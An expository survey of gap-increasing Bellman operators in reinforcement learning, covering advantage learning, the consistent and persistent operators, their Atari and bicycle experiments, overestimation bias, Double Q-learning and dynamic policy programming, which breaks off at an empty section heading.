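By the paper's Remark 1, operators that break the conditions can fail to reach $V^*$ from some starting tables, even in a problem with a single state. This can happen when an operator exceeds the upper bound or subtracts more than the whole shortfall $V(x) - Q(x,a)$.

Subtracting too much is the more serious failure. In the two-reward example, if each update subtracts 1.5 times the shortfall, the better action's shortfall changes from $D$ to $1.5D - 0.1$. If it starts at 1, it grows to 1.4, 2.0 and 2.9, and the better action never recovers. The state value settles at 9 instead of 10.

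Going above the ceiling can be harmless. An operator that adds a bonus of 0.1 to every Bellman update raises all the values by 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$. It doesn't meet the definition of optimality-preserving, but it still ranks the actions correctly, which is all an agent needs. Bellemare and colleagues left open whether weaker conditions would guarantee a correct ranking.

They also left open the case $\alpha = 1$, where an update may subtract the whole shortfall. Steps 1 and 2 of the proof don't use $\alpha$, and a small change to step 3 covers this case. With $\alpha = 1$, the floor means that each update raises an action's value by at least $TQ_k(x,a) - V_k(x)$. If this difference had a positive limit, the action's value would grow without bound, but it cannot exceed the state value. So no action's Bellman update exceeds $\tilde V$ in the limit, and the rest of the proof goes through.

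### Advantage learning

The operator that sits exactly on the floor is advantage learning:

$$T_{AL}\,Q(x,a) = TQ(x,a) - \alpha\,\big[V(x) - Q(x,a)\big]$$

It has the same limit as Baird's original rule at a time step of 1 but avoids the division by $K$, which Bellemare and colleagues believed would make it more stable. By Theorem 1 its state values converge to $V^*$. The Bellman operator uses a table only through its state values, so $TQ$ converges to $Q^*$, and the limiting action values satisfy

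$$\begin{aligned}
Q &= Q^* - \alpha\,(V^* - Q)\\
V^* - Q &= (V^* - Q^*) + \alpha\,(V^* - Q)\\
V^* - Q &= \frac{V^* - Q^*}{1-\alpha}
\end{aligned}$$

Advantage learning divides every shortfall by $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the gap in the cake example grows from 0.1 to 1.0. Each update multiplies the current gap by 0.9 and adds 0.1, so a gap that starts at zero reaches about 0.65 after ten updates.

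The stretched value of cake, −1.0, is not the return of any policy, because the lowest return any policy gets from state 1 is −0.18, the return from eating cake whenever possible. The consistent operator gives cake this value of −0.18, so in this example it widens the gap while keeping the value equal to the return of a policy. Advantage learning lets the designer make the gap as wide as they like, but the resulting values may not be the return of any policy.

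Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming*, proved the formula for the limit and extended it to updates that replace the maximum with a smoothed version. They tested the smoothed form on a chain of 11 states with a perfect model of the environment, and after 100,000 updates the gaps matched the prediction at every state. They also showed that at $\alpha = 1$ the values of suboptimal actions fall towards minus infinity, while the greedy policy is still optimal. In the cake example, the gap would grow by 0.1 at every update with this setting.

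### Where the consistent operator fits

The consistent operator is itself a form of advantage learning. It differs from the Bellman operator only when the next state equals the current one, which has probability $P(x\,|\,x,a)$. It then uses $Q(x,a)$ in place of $V(x)$, so

$$T_C\,Q(x,a) = TQ(x,a) - \gamma\,P(x\,|\,x,a)\,\big[V(x) - Q(x,a)\big]$$

This is advantage learning with $\alpha = \gamma\,P(x\,|\,x,a)$, which depends on the state and action. By the derivation above, the operator divides each shortfall by $1 - \gamma P(x\,|\,x,a)$. For cake the divisor is $1 - 0.45 = 0.55$, so the shortfall is again 0.18. Actions that always move the agent to a different state keep the shortfall they have in $Q^*$.

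In a problem with continuous states, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, but on a grid it often does in effect. Interpolation estimates the value of a point between grid points as a weighted average of its neighbours' values, and the weights work like probabilities of landing on each neighbour. If one short step moves the system 1% of the way to the next grid point, the old grid point keeps a weight of 0.99. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the operator then makes the action gap about 50 times as wide.

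This also deals with the shrinking of gaps at short time steps. If the system moves at $c$ grid cells per second and the discount is $\gamma$ per second, then for a short step $\Delta t$ the divisor is

$$1 - \gamma^{\Delta t}\,(1 - c\,\Delta t) \;\approx\; (c - \ln\gamma)\,\Delta t$$

The shortfall in $Q^*$ is about $\lambda\,\Delta t$, where $\lambda$ is again the action's rate of loss. The step length cancels, so the stored shortfall is about $\lambda/(c - \ln\gamma)$ at any frame rate. Baird got the same cancellation by setting $K = C\,\Delta t$ by hand, whereas here the grid determines the constant.

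If the agent interpolates action values instead of state values, the obvious version of the consistent operator does not preserve optimality. Inside the maximum over next actions $b$, it subtracts a multiple of $Q(z,b) - Q(z,a)$, where $z$ is the current grid point. When $b$ is worse than $a$ at $z$, this difference is negative, so subtracting it raises the value and can push the result above the ordinary update. Bellemare and colleagues note this problem and fix it by taking the smaller of the two updates at every step. Theorem 1 covers the resulting operator.

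### The persistent and lazy operators

Two more operators in the paper show how much freedom the conditions leave. *Persistent advantage learning* favours policies that seldom switch between actions:

$$T_{PAL}\,Q(x,a) = \max\Big\{T_{AL}\,Q(x,a),\; r(x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,Q(x',a)\Big\}$$

The new term is the value of repeating action $a$ in the next state. When repeating $a$ is nearly as good as taking the best action there, the operator removes most of the penalty on $a$.

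The *lazy operator* leaves $Q(x,a)$ unchanged whenever the floor and the ceiling both allow it, and otherwise applies the Bellman operator. It can converge to many different tables, depending on the initial values. In the cake example with $\alpha = 0.9$, a value for cake anywhere between −1.0 and −0.1 never changes. Bellemare and colleagues presented the operator as a curiosity, but it shows that the values of suboptimal actions don't need a unique limit.

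| Update in the cake example | Final action gap |
|---|---|
| Bellman | 0.10 |
| Consistent Bellman | 0.18 |
| Advantage learning, α = 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Advantage learning, α = 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Persistent advantage learning, α = 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Lazy, α = 0.9 | 0.10 to 1.00, depending on the start |

In this example, persistent advantage learning gives the same gap as the consistent operator because an agent that eats cake and stays in state 1 faces the same choice again. The term for repeating the action is then $-0.1 + 0.45\,Q$, which is higher than the advantage-learning value.

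Theorem 1 has since become a standard way to check new learning rules. *Mirror Descent Actor Critic via Bounded Advantage Learning* (2025) applies it to an agent that learns a separate policy alongside its action values. The paper shows that, in the limit as one of its operator's parameters goes to zero, the operator meets both conditions and so preserves optimality and widens gaps.

### Random coefficients

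The conditions in Theorem 1 apply to every single update. Lu, Squillante and Wu (2018), in *A Family of Robust Stochastic Operators for Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether they could hold only on average. Their update is

$$Q_{k+1}(x,a) = TQ_k(x,a) - \beta_k\,\big[V_k(x) - Q_k(x,a)\big]$$

where each $\beta_k$ is an independent random number that is never negative and has a mean of at most 1. A single $\beta_k$ can be larger than 1, and in most of their tests it was uniform between 0 and 2. They state that this update preserves optimality and widens gaps with probability 1, and that larger or more variable coefficients give larger gaps.

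The two-reward example shows why it can be enough for $\beta_k$ to average at most 1. Each update changes the better action's shortfall from $D$ to $\beta_k D - 0.1$. A draw of $\beta_k$ above 1 can increase the shortfall, but while the action is behind, the shortfall falls by at least 0.1 per update on average, so the action cannot stay behind forever.

The claim that more variable coefficients give larger gaps fails in the cake example. Once the state values have settled, each update changes the gap from $G$ to $0.1 + \beta_k G$. If $\beta_k$ is uniform between 0 and 2, the gap never settles. It is above about 0.7 half the time and occasionally very large, but it falls back to almost 0.1 whenever $\beta_k$ is close to zero. Gap-increasing is defined by the lowest level to which the gap keeps returning, so by that measure this rule does not widen the gap at all, although the gap is wider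 at most moments, which could still help an agent. A constant $\beta_k = 1$, with the same mean and no variability, makes the gap grow without limit.

Lu and colleagues tested the rule with tabular Q-learning on four standard control problems, dividing the continuous states into bins and running 20 trials per problem. They measured the action gap on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing its tip up to a target height, in 40 further trials after 100,000 episodes of training.

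| Result | Bellman | Consistent Bellman | Random, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot: mean action gap | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Mountain Car: steps to the goal (lower is better) | 129.9 | 127.6 | 122.7 |
| Cart Pole: steps upright (higher is better) | 183.7 | 184.1 | 190.9 |
| Lunar Lander: score (higher is better) | −241.9 | −188.4 | −167.5 |

The random rule did best on every problem. Its results on Mountain Car also varied less, with a standard deviation of 7 steps against 33 for the Bellman operator. The consistent operator did not widen the measured gap.

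Referees for NeurIPS 2019 doubted that these results supported the theory. One noted that the averages on Cart Pole differ by about 7 steps while the standard deviations are between 19 and 29. The same referee asked for a comparison with ordinary advantage learning at a constant $\alpha$ close to 1, to show whether the randomness adds anything. Lu and colleagues reported that uniform draws between 0 and 2 tended to beat a constant coefficient of 1, but gave no scores for this comparison in the main text. Another referee suggested that the random rule may do better only because it makes the agent explore more. Two of the three referees also questioned steps in the proofs. NeurIPS accepted the paper as important and original, and asked for clearer proofs.

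Kadurha, Leko Moutouo and Gaba (2025), in *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms*, replaced the random coefficient with a fixed schedule $\beta$ that shrinks to zero fast enough for its sum to be finite. Their operator also replaces the maximum with the average value under the agent's current policy. In tests with tabular Q-learning and 10,000 runs per problem, the new operator learned faster and reached higher rewards than the Bellman operator on Mountain Car and Cart Pole. It made no difference on Acrobot, which Kadurha and colleagues attribute to the coarse grid they had to use because of limited computer memory. The consistent operator again performed almost the same as the Bellman operator.

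As $\beta$ goes to zero, the update turns back into the Bellman update and the gaps return to those of $Q^*$, so these gains cannot come from a lasting increase in the gap. If the tests on the two easier problems are representative, the benefit arises early in training, when the estimates are poor and a temporary penalty on low-valued actions changes which actions the agent tries.

### When a wider gap does not help

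All these guarantees assume that the agent can store the result of every update exactly. A grid or a neural network can only store an approximation, and widening the gap can make the values harder to approximate. Suppose the state is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, with $Q^*(x,1) = x$ and $Q^*(x,2) = 1 - x$. Straight lines represent both exactly. They cross at 0.5, where the best action changes. Advantage learning at $\alpha = 0.9$ turns the values of action 1 into

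$$Q(x,1) = \begin{cases} 19x - 9 & \text{if } x < 0.5\\ x & \text{if } x \ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

and those of action 2 into the mirror image. Each function now has a sharp bend at 0.5, because it includes the state value $V^*$, which bends there.

If the agent fits straight lines to these values using the same states for both actions, the two errors cancel and the lines still cross at 0.5. But agents rarely try every action in the same states. Suppose the data for action 1 come only from states above 0.5, while the data for action 2 cover the whole range evenly. The least-squares lines are then $x$ for action 1 and $3.25 - 10x$ for action 2, and they cross at about 0.30. The agent picks the wrong action everywhere between 0.30 and 0.5. With lines fitted to $Q^*$ from the same data, it would make no mistakes.

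Errors can also grow with the gap when they don't come from the function class. Suppose every update in the cake example overestimates the value of cake by the same amount $u$. Under the Bellman operator, its value settles at $-0.1 + u$. Under advantage learning, it settles at $(-0.1 + u)/(1-\alpha)$, or $-1 + 10u$ at $\alpha = 0.9$. The gap and the error are both ten times larger, so the agent still starts to prefer cake once $u$ exceeds 0.1, and advantage learning has not made it any more robust to this kind of error. Errors that vary randomly from one update to the next partly cancel, so they grow less than the gap.

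The analysis by Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya (2019), in *Theoretical Analysis of Efficiency and Robustness of Softmax and Gap-Increasing Operators*, supports this distinction in general. They found that rules that combine a gap-increasing term with the maximum are resilient to random errors but not to non-random ones, such as the systematic misfit of a grid or network.

As one of the referees for Lu and colleagues pointed out, Farahmand's theorem does not automatically apply to widened gaps, because it concerns the gaps of $Q^*$. When a rule stretches the values, the bound on the loss falls only if the largest error grows by a smaller factor than the gaps do. None of the proofs above establishes this, so experiments are needed to tell whether these rules help a real agent.

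## Tests on a simulated bicycle and on Atari games

Bellemare and colleagues tested their operators on a simulated bicycle, with action values stored on a coarse grid, and on 60 Atari games, with action values estimated by a deep network. In both tests, the agent could not store every update exactly.

### The bicycle

The agent has to keep the bicycle upright and ride it to a goal one kilometre to the north. It makes a decision every hundredth of a second, and a successful ride takes at least 50,000 steps. The state consists of six numbers, four for the angles and angular velocities that matter for balance and two for the direction and distance of the goal.

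Bellemare and colleagues stored action values on two grids, one with 10 points per variable (a million points in all) and one with 8 (about 262,000). They used value iteration and updated every grid point in each round, so the comparison does not depend on how well an agent explores. Each update moved a stored value a tenth of the way towards its new target.

The grid is very coarse for this task. One cell covers 36 degrees of the direction to the goal, while a single step changes that direction by less than 0.2 degrees. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the agent also looks only about one second ahead on a ride of more than eight minutes. It therefore needs a small reward at each step to guide it. This reward is positive while the bicycle points within about 69 degrees of the goal and negative otherwise.

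On the 10-point grid, the consistent Bellman operator needed fewer iterations than the ordinary Bellman operator to produce policies that balanced safely, and these policies also reached the goal sooner. The ordinary operator's early policies circled the goal forever. On the 8-point grid, the consistent operator found a way to the goal and the ordinary operator never did. Advantage learning and persistent advantage learning, both with $\alpha = 0.1$, also beat the ordinary operator but were slightly unstable on the 8-point grid.

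Bellemare and colleagues attribute the result to the lower values of suboptimal actions at the grid points, which they say lead to better choices inside the cells. But stretching all the gaps equally would not have this effect by itself. If every action's gap below the state value becomes ten times larger at the surrounding grid points and the state values stay the same, the interpolated gaps inside the cell also become ten times larger, and the actions rank as before.

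The operators can still change the choices in other ways. The consistent operator increases some actions' shortfalls more than others. Larger shortfalls also lower the estimated value of states where neighbouring grid points have different best actions, and later updates pass these lower values back to earlier states. When values are stored exactly, $\alpha = 0.1$ makes shortfalls only 11% larger, so tolerating larger errors probably doesn't explain all of advantage learning's gain on the bicycle.

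### Sixty Atari games

For the Atari tests, Bellemare and colleagues changed only DQN's learning rule. With advantage learning, the target for action $a$ in state $x$ becomes

$$r + \gamma \max_b Q^-(x',b) - \alpha\,\big[\max_b Q^-(x,b) - Q^-(x,a)\big]$$

where $Q^-$ is the target network. Both new operators performed worse when the correction in brackets came from the network in training, probably because part of the target then shifted with every update.

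They chose $\alpha$ using five games: Asterix, Beam Rider, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They tried seven values from 0, which is plain DQN, to 1, which their theorem does not cover. For each operator, they hand-picked the value that seemed to give the best scores and used it on the other 55 games.

The first experiment used sticky actions, which means that on every frame the environment repeated the previous action with probability 0.25. Agents received no signal when they lost a life. They trained for 100 million frames, about 19 days of play, in each of 10 independent trials per game. Bellemare and colleagues used paired t-tests at the 99% level to compare the scores after training.

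| Result against DQN, out of 60 games | Advantage learning | Persistent advantage learning |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 37 | 35 |
| Significantly worse | 1 (Atlantis) | 1 (James Bond) |
| No significant difference | 22 | 24 |

If the operators had made no difference, 60 tests at this significance level would produce fewer than one significant result on average, so chance cannot explain these counts. Persistent advantage learning was significantly better than advantage learning on 16 games and worse on 6.

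The second experiment copied the original DQN set-up, with 200 million frames, no random repeats, and training episodes that ended when a life was lost. It ran only three trials per game. Across games, advantage learning improved on DQN by a median of 8.4% and a mean of 27.0%, and persistent advantage learning by a median of 9.1% and a mean of 32.5%. The means are far above the medians, which indicates that a minority of games provided much of the gain.

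| Highest score | DQN | Advantage learning | Persistent advantage learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,075 | 12,852 | 19,565 |
| Wizard of Wor | 2,410 | 9,541 | 10,254 |
| Seaquest | 5,458 | 8,671 | 13,231 |
| Road Runner | 38,042 | 52,351 | 37,856 |
| Video Pinball | 611,841 | 543,504 | 542,052 |
| Chopper Command | 8,196 | 5,431 | 5,735 |
| Venture | 374 | 199 | 244 |

Asterix and Seaquest were among the games used for tuning, so their gains may be somewhat inflated. The score on Wizard of Wor, which was not used for tuning, roughly quadrupled.

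### One episode of Space Invaders

To see how the operators affected the values, Bellemare and colleagues recorded one episode of Space Invaders played by a trained DQN agent. They then used the three trained networks to compute the value and action gap of every state in that episode. The gaps were much larger under both new operators, and the value estimates were lower and closer to the return an agent could actually get.

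The fall in the estimates is unexpected because the operators are supposed to leave state values unchanged. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that it comes from less overestimation. Taking a maximum causes the most bias when the action values are close together, so wider gaps should reduce it. If so, the higher scores could come from more accurate targets as well as from fewer action flips.

### How a gap reduces the upward bias

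Take the first section's example again, with two actions, a gap of $g$ and independent noise of standard deviation $s$ in each estimate. The larger estimate equals the better action's estimate plus any amount by which the worse action's estimate exceeds it. On average, it lies above the true best value by

$$\sqrt2\,s\,\varphi\Big(\frac{g}{\sqrt2\,s}\Big) - g\,\Phi\Big(-\frac{g}{\sqrt2\,s}\Big)$$

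where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. With equal actions this is $s/\sqrt\pi$, or about $0.56s$. With a gap of $2s$ it is only $0.05s$.

The bias also accumulates, because each target includes the overestimate at the next state. If all states were alike and the noise were new at every update, the values would end up too high by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the one-step bias, or 99 times at $\gamma = 0.99$. The overestimate would then be about $56s$ for tied actions and $5s$ for gaps of $2s$. Advantage learning with $\alpha = 0.9$ widens a true gap of $0.2s$ to $2s$, which cuts the one-step bias from $0.47s$ to $0.05s$ if the noise does not grow with the gap.

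The calculation assumes random noise, but overestimation can occur without it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a lower bound on the overestimation in a state with $m$ equally good actions. If the errors average to zero across the actions and their mean square is $C$, the largest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, whatever the source of the errors.

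They also showed that approximation error alone can cause overestimation. In their example, ten actions have identical true values in every state, and they fit a polynomial for each action to the exact values at a few states. The sampled states differ between actions, so the ten curves differ, and their maximum is above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial fits the sampled states better but overestimates more between them.

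### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt had proposed a direct remedy, Double Q-learning, in 2010. The agent learns two sets of action values, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, from different experiences. To update $Q_1$, it picks the best next action according to $Q_1$ but takes that action's value from $Q_2$:

$$r + \gamma\,Q_2\big(x',\,\arg\max_b Q_1(x',b)\big)$$

An action that looks good in $Q_1$ by chance is no more likely to look good in $Q_2$. But the action chosen using $Q_1$ is sometimes the worse one, so the average target is too low by exactly the expected one-step loss in the first section's table.

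| Gap | Bias with one set of values | Bias with two independent sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56s | 0 |
| 0.5s | +0.35s | −0.18s |
| s | +0.20s | −0.24s |
| 2s | +0.05s | −0.16s |
| 4s | +0.001s | −0.01s |

In this example, Double Q-learning reduces the size of the bias only where the gap is small compared with the noise.

Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to deep networks with little change to DQN. In Double DQN, the network being trained chooses the next action and the target network estimates its value. They found that DQN overestimated action values in all 49 games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's value estimates grew enormously, and its scores fell when the overestimation began. Double DQN raised the median human-normalised score from 93.5% to 114.7% and the mean from 241.1% to 330.3%.

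Some games got worse. Centipede fell from 8,309 to 4,139 points, and scores also dropped in Chopper Command and Venture. Overestimation is not always harmful, since DQN played Pong optimally even though it overestimated slightly.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games, because its target network is an older copy of the network in training. They trained an agent with one network body and two separate outputs, each with its own set of action values. This agent overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and scored higher in 47. Using two fully separate networks reduced the estimates further, often to below the true returns, but improved scores less. Giving each of these networks its own replay memory lowered the estimates even more and substantially hurt performance.

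### What the gap can explain

The Atari experiments are good evidence that advantage learning improves DQN, because the agents differed only in their learning rule. The experiments are much weaker evidence that the wider action gap caused the improvement. Bellemare and colleagues measured action gaps in one episode of one game, and they did not test whether the games where the gap widened most also had the largest gains.

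Some results fit the overestimation account. Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where DQN's value estimates grew out of control, are among the games where the new operators helped most. Scores on Chopper Command and Venture fell under both advantage learning and Double DQN. This overlap is only suggestive, because overestimation is strongest where action gaps are small. The lower estimates could also have a simpler cause, since advantage learning's correction can only lower a target, and in a network with shared weights, lowering one action's value can lower the others.

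A wider gap was not always better, either. At the same $\alpha$, persistent advantage learning never widens exact gaps more than advantage learning does, yet it scored higher in more of their direct comparisons. It favors repeating actions, which may help in games with 15 decisions a second, regardless of the effect on the gap.

More recent measurements have not separated the two explanations. The value-sharing layer of Nagarajan and colleagues changed both quantities. They measured the relative action gap, here the gap divided by the absolute value of the average Q-value. This ratio also rises when the values shrink and the gap stays the same. For example, a gap of 0.1 is 1% of an average value of 10 and 2% of an average value of 5. They say the layer's effect on both quantities still has no mechanistic explanation.

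To separate the effect of wider action gaps from that of more accurate value estimates, an experiment would have to change one and hold the other fixed, for example by widening the gaps in an agent whose value estimates are already accurate.

### How evaluation has changed

The scores in the second Atari experiment are the highest each agent reached, a practice from the original DQN work. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) criticised that work for training once per game and for picking the best weights from the whole run. Picking the best weights can hide that an agent learned well and then collapsed. The best of many noisy evaluations is also biased upward, for the same reason as the maximum over noisy action values.

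Machado and colleagues recommended reporting the average score over the last training episodes instead, ending episodes only when the game is over, and using sticky actions. They showed why randomness matters with the Brute, a program that memorises successful sequences of actions and does not use the screen. With sticky actions, its score on Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell from 3,501 to 3,123. The first experiment of Bellemare and colleagues already used sticky actions and no life signal, so its results are closer to current practice than the better-known percentages from the second.

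*Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for Atari experiments, has sticky actions on by default. In its experiments, sticky actions usually lowered scores, but Rainbow, a later agent that combines several improvements to DQN, still beat DQN. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) concluded from a comparison on three games that scores are not comparable between agents that receive life information and agents that don't.

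Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five agents 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games with short training. Median scores from different runs of the same agent could differ by 20%, even with 100 runs. The 8.4% and 9.1% are medians of improvements, a slightly different statistic, but with three trials per game there is little reason to think the difference between them is real.

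Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs across games, with an interval for its uncertainty. They advise against significance tests because these sort results into two classes and do not show the size of an effect. Advantage learning may well have helped a little on some of the 22 games without a significant difference, and the improvement on some of the 37 games may be small.

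An interval for the average does not show how much individual runs differ. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the interval shrinks as researchers add runs, while the spread between runs stays the same. They propose reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs on each task. Three trials per game are far too few to estimate that range.

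*Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) shows, in theory and in Atari experiments, that algorithms can rank differently after long training than after 100,000 steps. The gains from advantage learning at 100 and 200 million frames may therefore not carry over to agents trained on much less data.

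## Why advantage learning resists noise: averaging of past errors, and Munchausen reinforcement learning

Advantage learning raised DQN's scores on most Atari games, but a wider action gap can't explain this on its own, because errors in the stored values can grow along with the gap. Work between 2010 and 2020 offered the more specific explanation that advantage learning averages the errors of many past updates, so random errors partly cancel while the gap builds up. The same work led to Munchausen reinforcement learning, a smoothed form of advantage learning with higher Atari scores.

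### A problem with one state

Take a problem with one state, two actions and no future reward. Each action's true value is then its average reward, and the two values differ by $g$. At every update the agent receives a new estimate of each reward, with independent noise of standard deviation $s$. Advantage learning sets each action's new value to this estimate minus $\alpha$ times the amount by which its old value fell below the state value. The state value is the same for both actions, so it cancels when we subtract one update from the other. The difference $d$ between the two stored values therefore follows

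$$d_{k+1} = g + \alpha\,d_k + n_k$$

where $n_k$ is the difference between the two noise terms and has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,s$. After many updates this gives

$$d_k \approx \sum_{j\ge0}\alpha^j\,\big(g + n_{k-1-j}\big)$$

The stored difference is a weighted sum of all the past measurements of the gap. The contributions of $g$ add up to $g/(1-\alpha)$, the stretched gap derived earlier. The noise terms are independent, so their variances add, and their sum has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt2\,s/\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$. Dividing one by the other shows that the ratio of gap to noise improves by a factor of

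$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}}$$

| α | Gap grows by | Noise grows by | Ratio improves by | Chance of a flip if g = 0.5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1 | 14.1 | under 0.0001% |

At $\alpha = 0.9$ the agent chooses as well as if it had averaged 19 independent measurements of the gap.

The improvement depends on the errors changing from one update to the next. An error that is the same at every update grows exactly as much as the gap, as in the cake example, so there is no improvement. Errors in practice are probably partly correlated between updates. If noise terms $k$ updates apart have correlation $\rho^k$, the improvement is multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-\alpha\rho)/(1+\alpha\rho)}$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, it falls from 4.4 at $\rho = 0$ to 2.7 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 1.4 at $\rho = 0.9$.

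In this problem, ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate of $1-\alpha$ would reduce the noise by just as much, because it also averages past targets with weights that shrink by $\alpha$. But it is slower when values have to spread from state to state, because a small learning rate slows every change, including changes to the state values. With a discount of 0.99, a learning rate of 0.1 takes about 2,300 updates to guarantee a tenfold reduction of the initial error, compared with 230 for full updates. Advantage learning averages the *differences* between actions but applies each new target for the greedy action in full, so the same guarantee takes about 240 updates at $\alpha = 0.9$, as derived below. In his doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kozuno (2020) found the same advantage over a small learning rate in the related task of estimating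 the value of a fixed policy.

### Dynamic policy programming

The first guarantee based on averaged errors came from a method that started from policies instead of gaps. Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010), in *Dynamic Policy Programming*, which appeared in a journal in 2012, added a penalty to the reward for moving away from a baseline policy $\bar\pi$. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

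$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a|x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\bar\pi(a|x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. For example, changing the probabilities of two actions from 50:50 to 90:10 gives a divergence of 0.37.

The penalised problem has an exact solution, in which the new policy multiplies each baseline probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value. Azar and colleagues then make the new policy the next baseline and repeat. They store both the policy and the values in one table of action preferences $\Psi$, with the update

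$$\Psi_{k+1}(x,a) = r(x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[M_\eta\Psi_k(x')\big] + \Psi_k(x,a) - M_\eta\Psi_k(x)$$

where $M_\eta$ is a weighted average over actions that gives preferred actions more weight. The larger the parameter $\eta$, the weaker the penalty and the closer $M_\eta$ is to the maximum. When it equals the maximum, the rule is advantage learning with $\alpha = 1$.

For ordinary approximate value iteration, the long-run loss is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest error of a single update. Azar and colleagues proved a bound for dynamic policy programming with the same factor, but it multiplies the largest *average* error over all updates so far. If the errors at some state alternate between +1 and −1, that state contributes an error of 1 to the first bound, while its contribution to the second approaches 0. Independent errors with mean zero average out over time, so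 dynamic policy programming converges to an optimal policy however large each error is. Value iteration has no such guarantee, because its greedy policy depends only on the latest estimate. Kozuno and colleagues later found a factor of 2 missing from the bound for a finite number of updates, but the correction does not affect the averaging.

Azar and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems of 2,500 states each, with a discount of 0.995 and 100,000 samples for each state-action pair. They ran each algorithm for 30 seconds on the first two problems and 60 seconds on the third, and averaged the results of 50 runs. They set $\eta$ to infinity, so these are also results for advantage learning at $\alpha = 1$.

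| Largest loss of the final policy | Dynamic policy programming | Q-learning, best learning rate | Value iteration on an estimated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain with two exits | 0.05 | 4.08 | 16.60 |
| Combination lock | 0.20 | 18.18 | 69.33 |
| Grid with dangerous borders | 0.32 | 1.46 | 5.67 |

The improvement over Q-learning was about 90-fold on the lock and fivefold on the grid. All three problems have random transitions and exact tables, the setting where averaging should help most. The fixed computing time may also have affected the ranking, since value iteration on a model takes more computation per update.

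### The cost of a long memory

Averaging over all past updates also keeps old mistakes in the average. The 2017 analysis by Kozuno and colleagues covers everything between value iteration at $\alpha = 0$ and dynamic policy programming at $\alpha = 1$, and gave advantage learning its first performance bound for approximate updates. The error that enters the bound is, in the long run,

$$\bar\varepsilon_k = (1-\alpha)\sum_{j\ge0}\alpha^j\,\varepsilon_{k-j}$$

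where $\varepsilon_k$ is the error of update $k$. This is the weighted average from the one-state problem. For independent errors its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)}$ times that of a single error, or 0.23 times at $\alpha = 0.9$.

The bound also gives the weight that an error from the first update still has after $k$ more updates:

$$D_k = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{k}\alpha^i\,\gamma^{k-i}}{\sum_{i=0}^{k}\alpha^i}$$

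The same expression describes how fast the influence of the starting table fades. At a discount of 0.99 the two effects compare as follows.

| α | Random error that remains | Updates until an early error has a tenth of its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 230 |
| 0.9 | 23% | 240 |
| 0.95 | 16% | 250 |
| 0.99 | 7% | 360 |
| 0.999 | 2% | 750 |
| 1 | falls towards 0 | 1,000 |

Raising $\alpha$ to about 0.95 reduces noise with almost no loss of learning speed. Above that, each further reduction in noise slows learning substantially. The threshold depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Averaging noticeably slows learning once its memory, about $1/(1-\alpha)$ updates, is comparable to the planning horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

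Kozuno and colleagues saw this drawback in a chain of 11 states, with 2,500 training episodes and 20 runs. At $\alpha = 0.8$ the agent did better than ordinary value iteration. At $\alpha = 1$ it learned much more slowly, because early updates had made the wrong action look better and later updates took a long time to outweigh them.

Kozuno also showed that when errors do not cancel, the total weight of all past errors in the worst case is $1/(1-\gamma)$ for every $\alpha$, so advantage learning has no better guarantee than value iteration against such errors. He proved that this bound is tight with an example in which errors make two actions tie in one state of a deterministic chain. One greedy policy then stays in that state forever and receives a negative reward at every step, and its loss comes arbitrarily close to the bound.

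His analysis suggests smoothing the maximum as a remedy. A greedy policy can switch completely from one action to another after a tiny change in the values, whereas a softmax policy, which picks actions with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, changes gradually. Its performance bound reduces the factor on the errors by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but adds a term that grows with how much successive policies can differ. Smoothing also leaves a permanent bias, since the agent optimises a slightly different objective. The bound on the resulting loss is proportional to $(1-\alpha)/\beta$, so a large $\alpha$ makes it small. Gap-widening and smoothing therefore work better together than either does alone.

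The 2017 tests are also relevant to the alternative explanation from the previous section, that advantage learning helps by reducing overestimation. On a chain of 51 states with 11 actions, the agents that used the maximum overestimated most, and a larger $\alpha$ reduced the overestimation. When the errors are random, the two explanations overlap, because noise averaging would also reduce overestimation: the maximum over less noisy values has less upward bias.

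### KL regularisation as averaging

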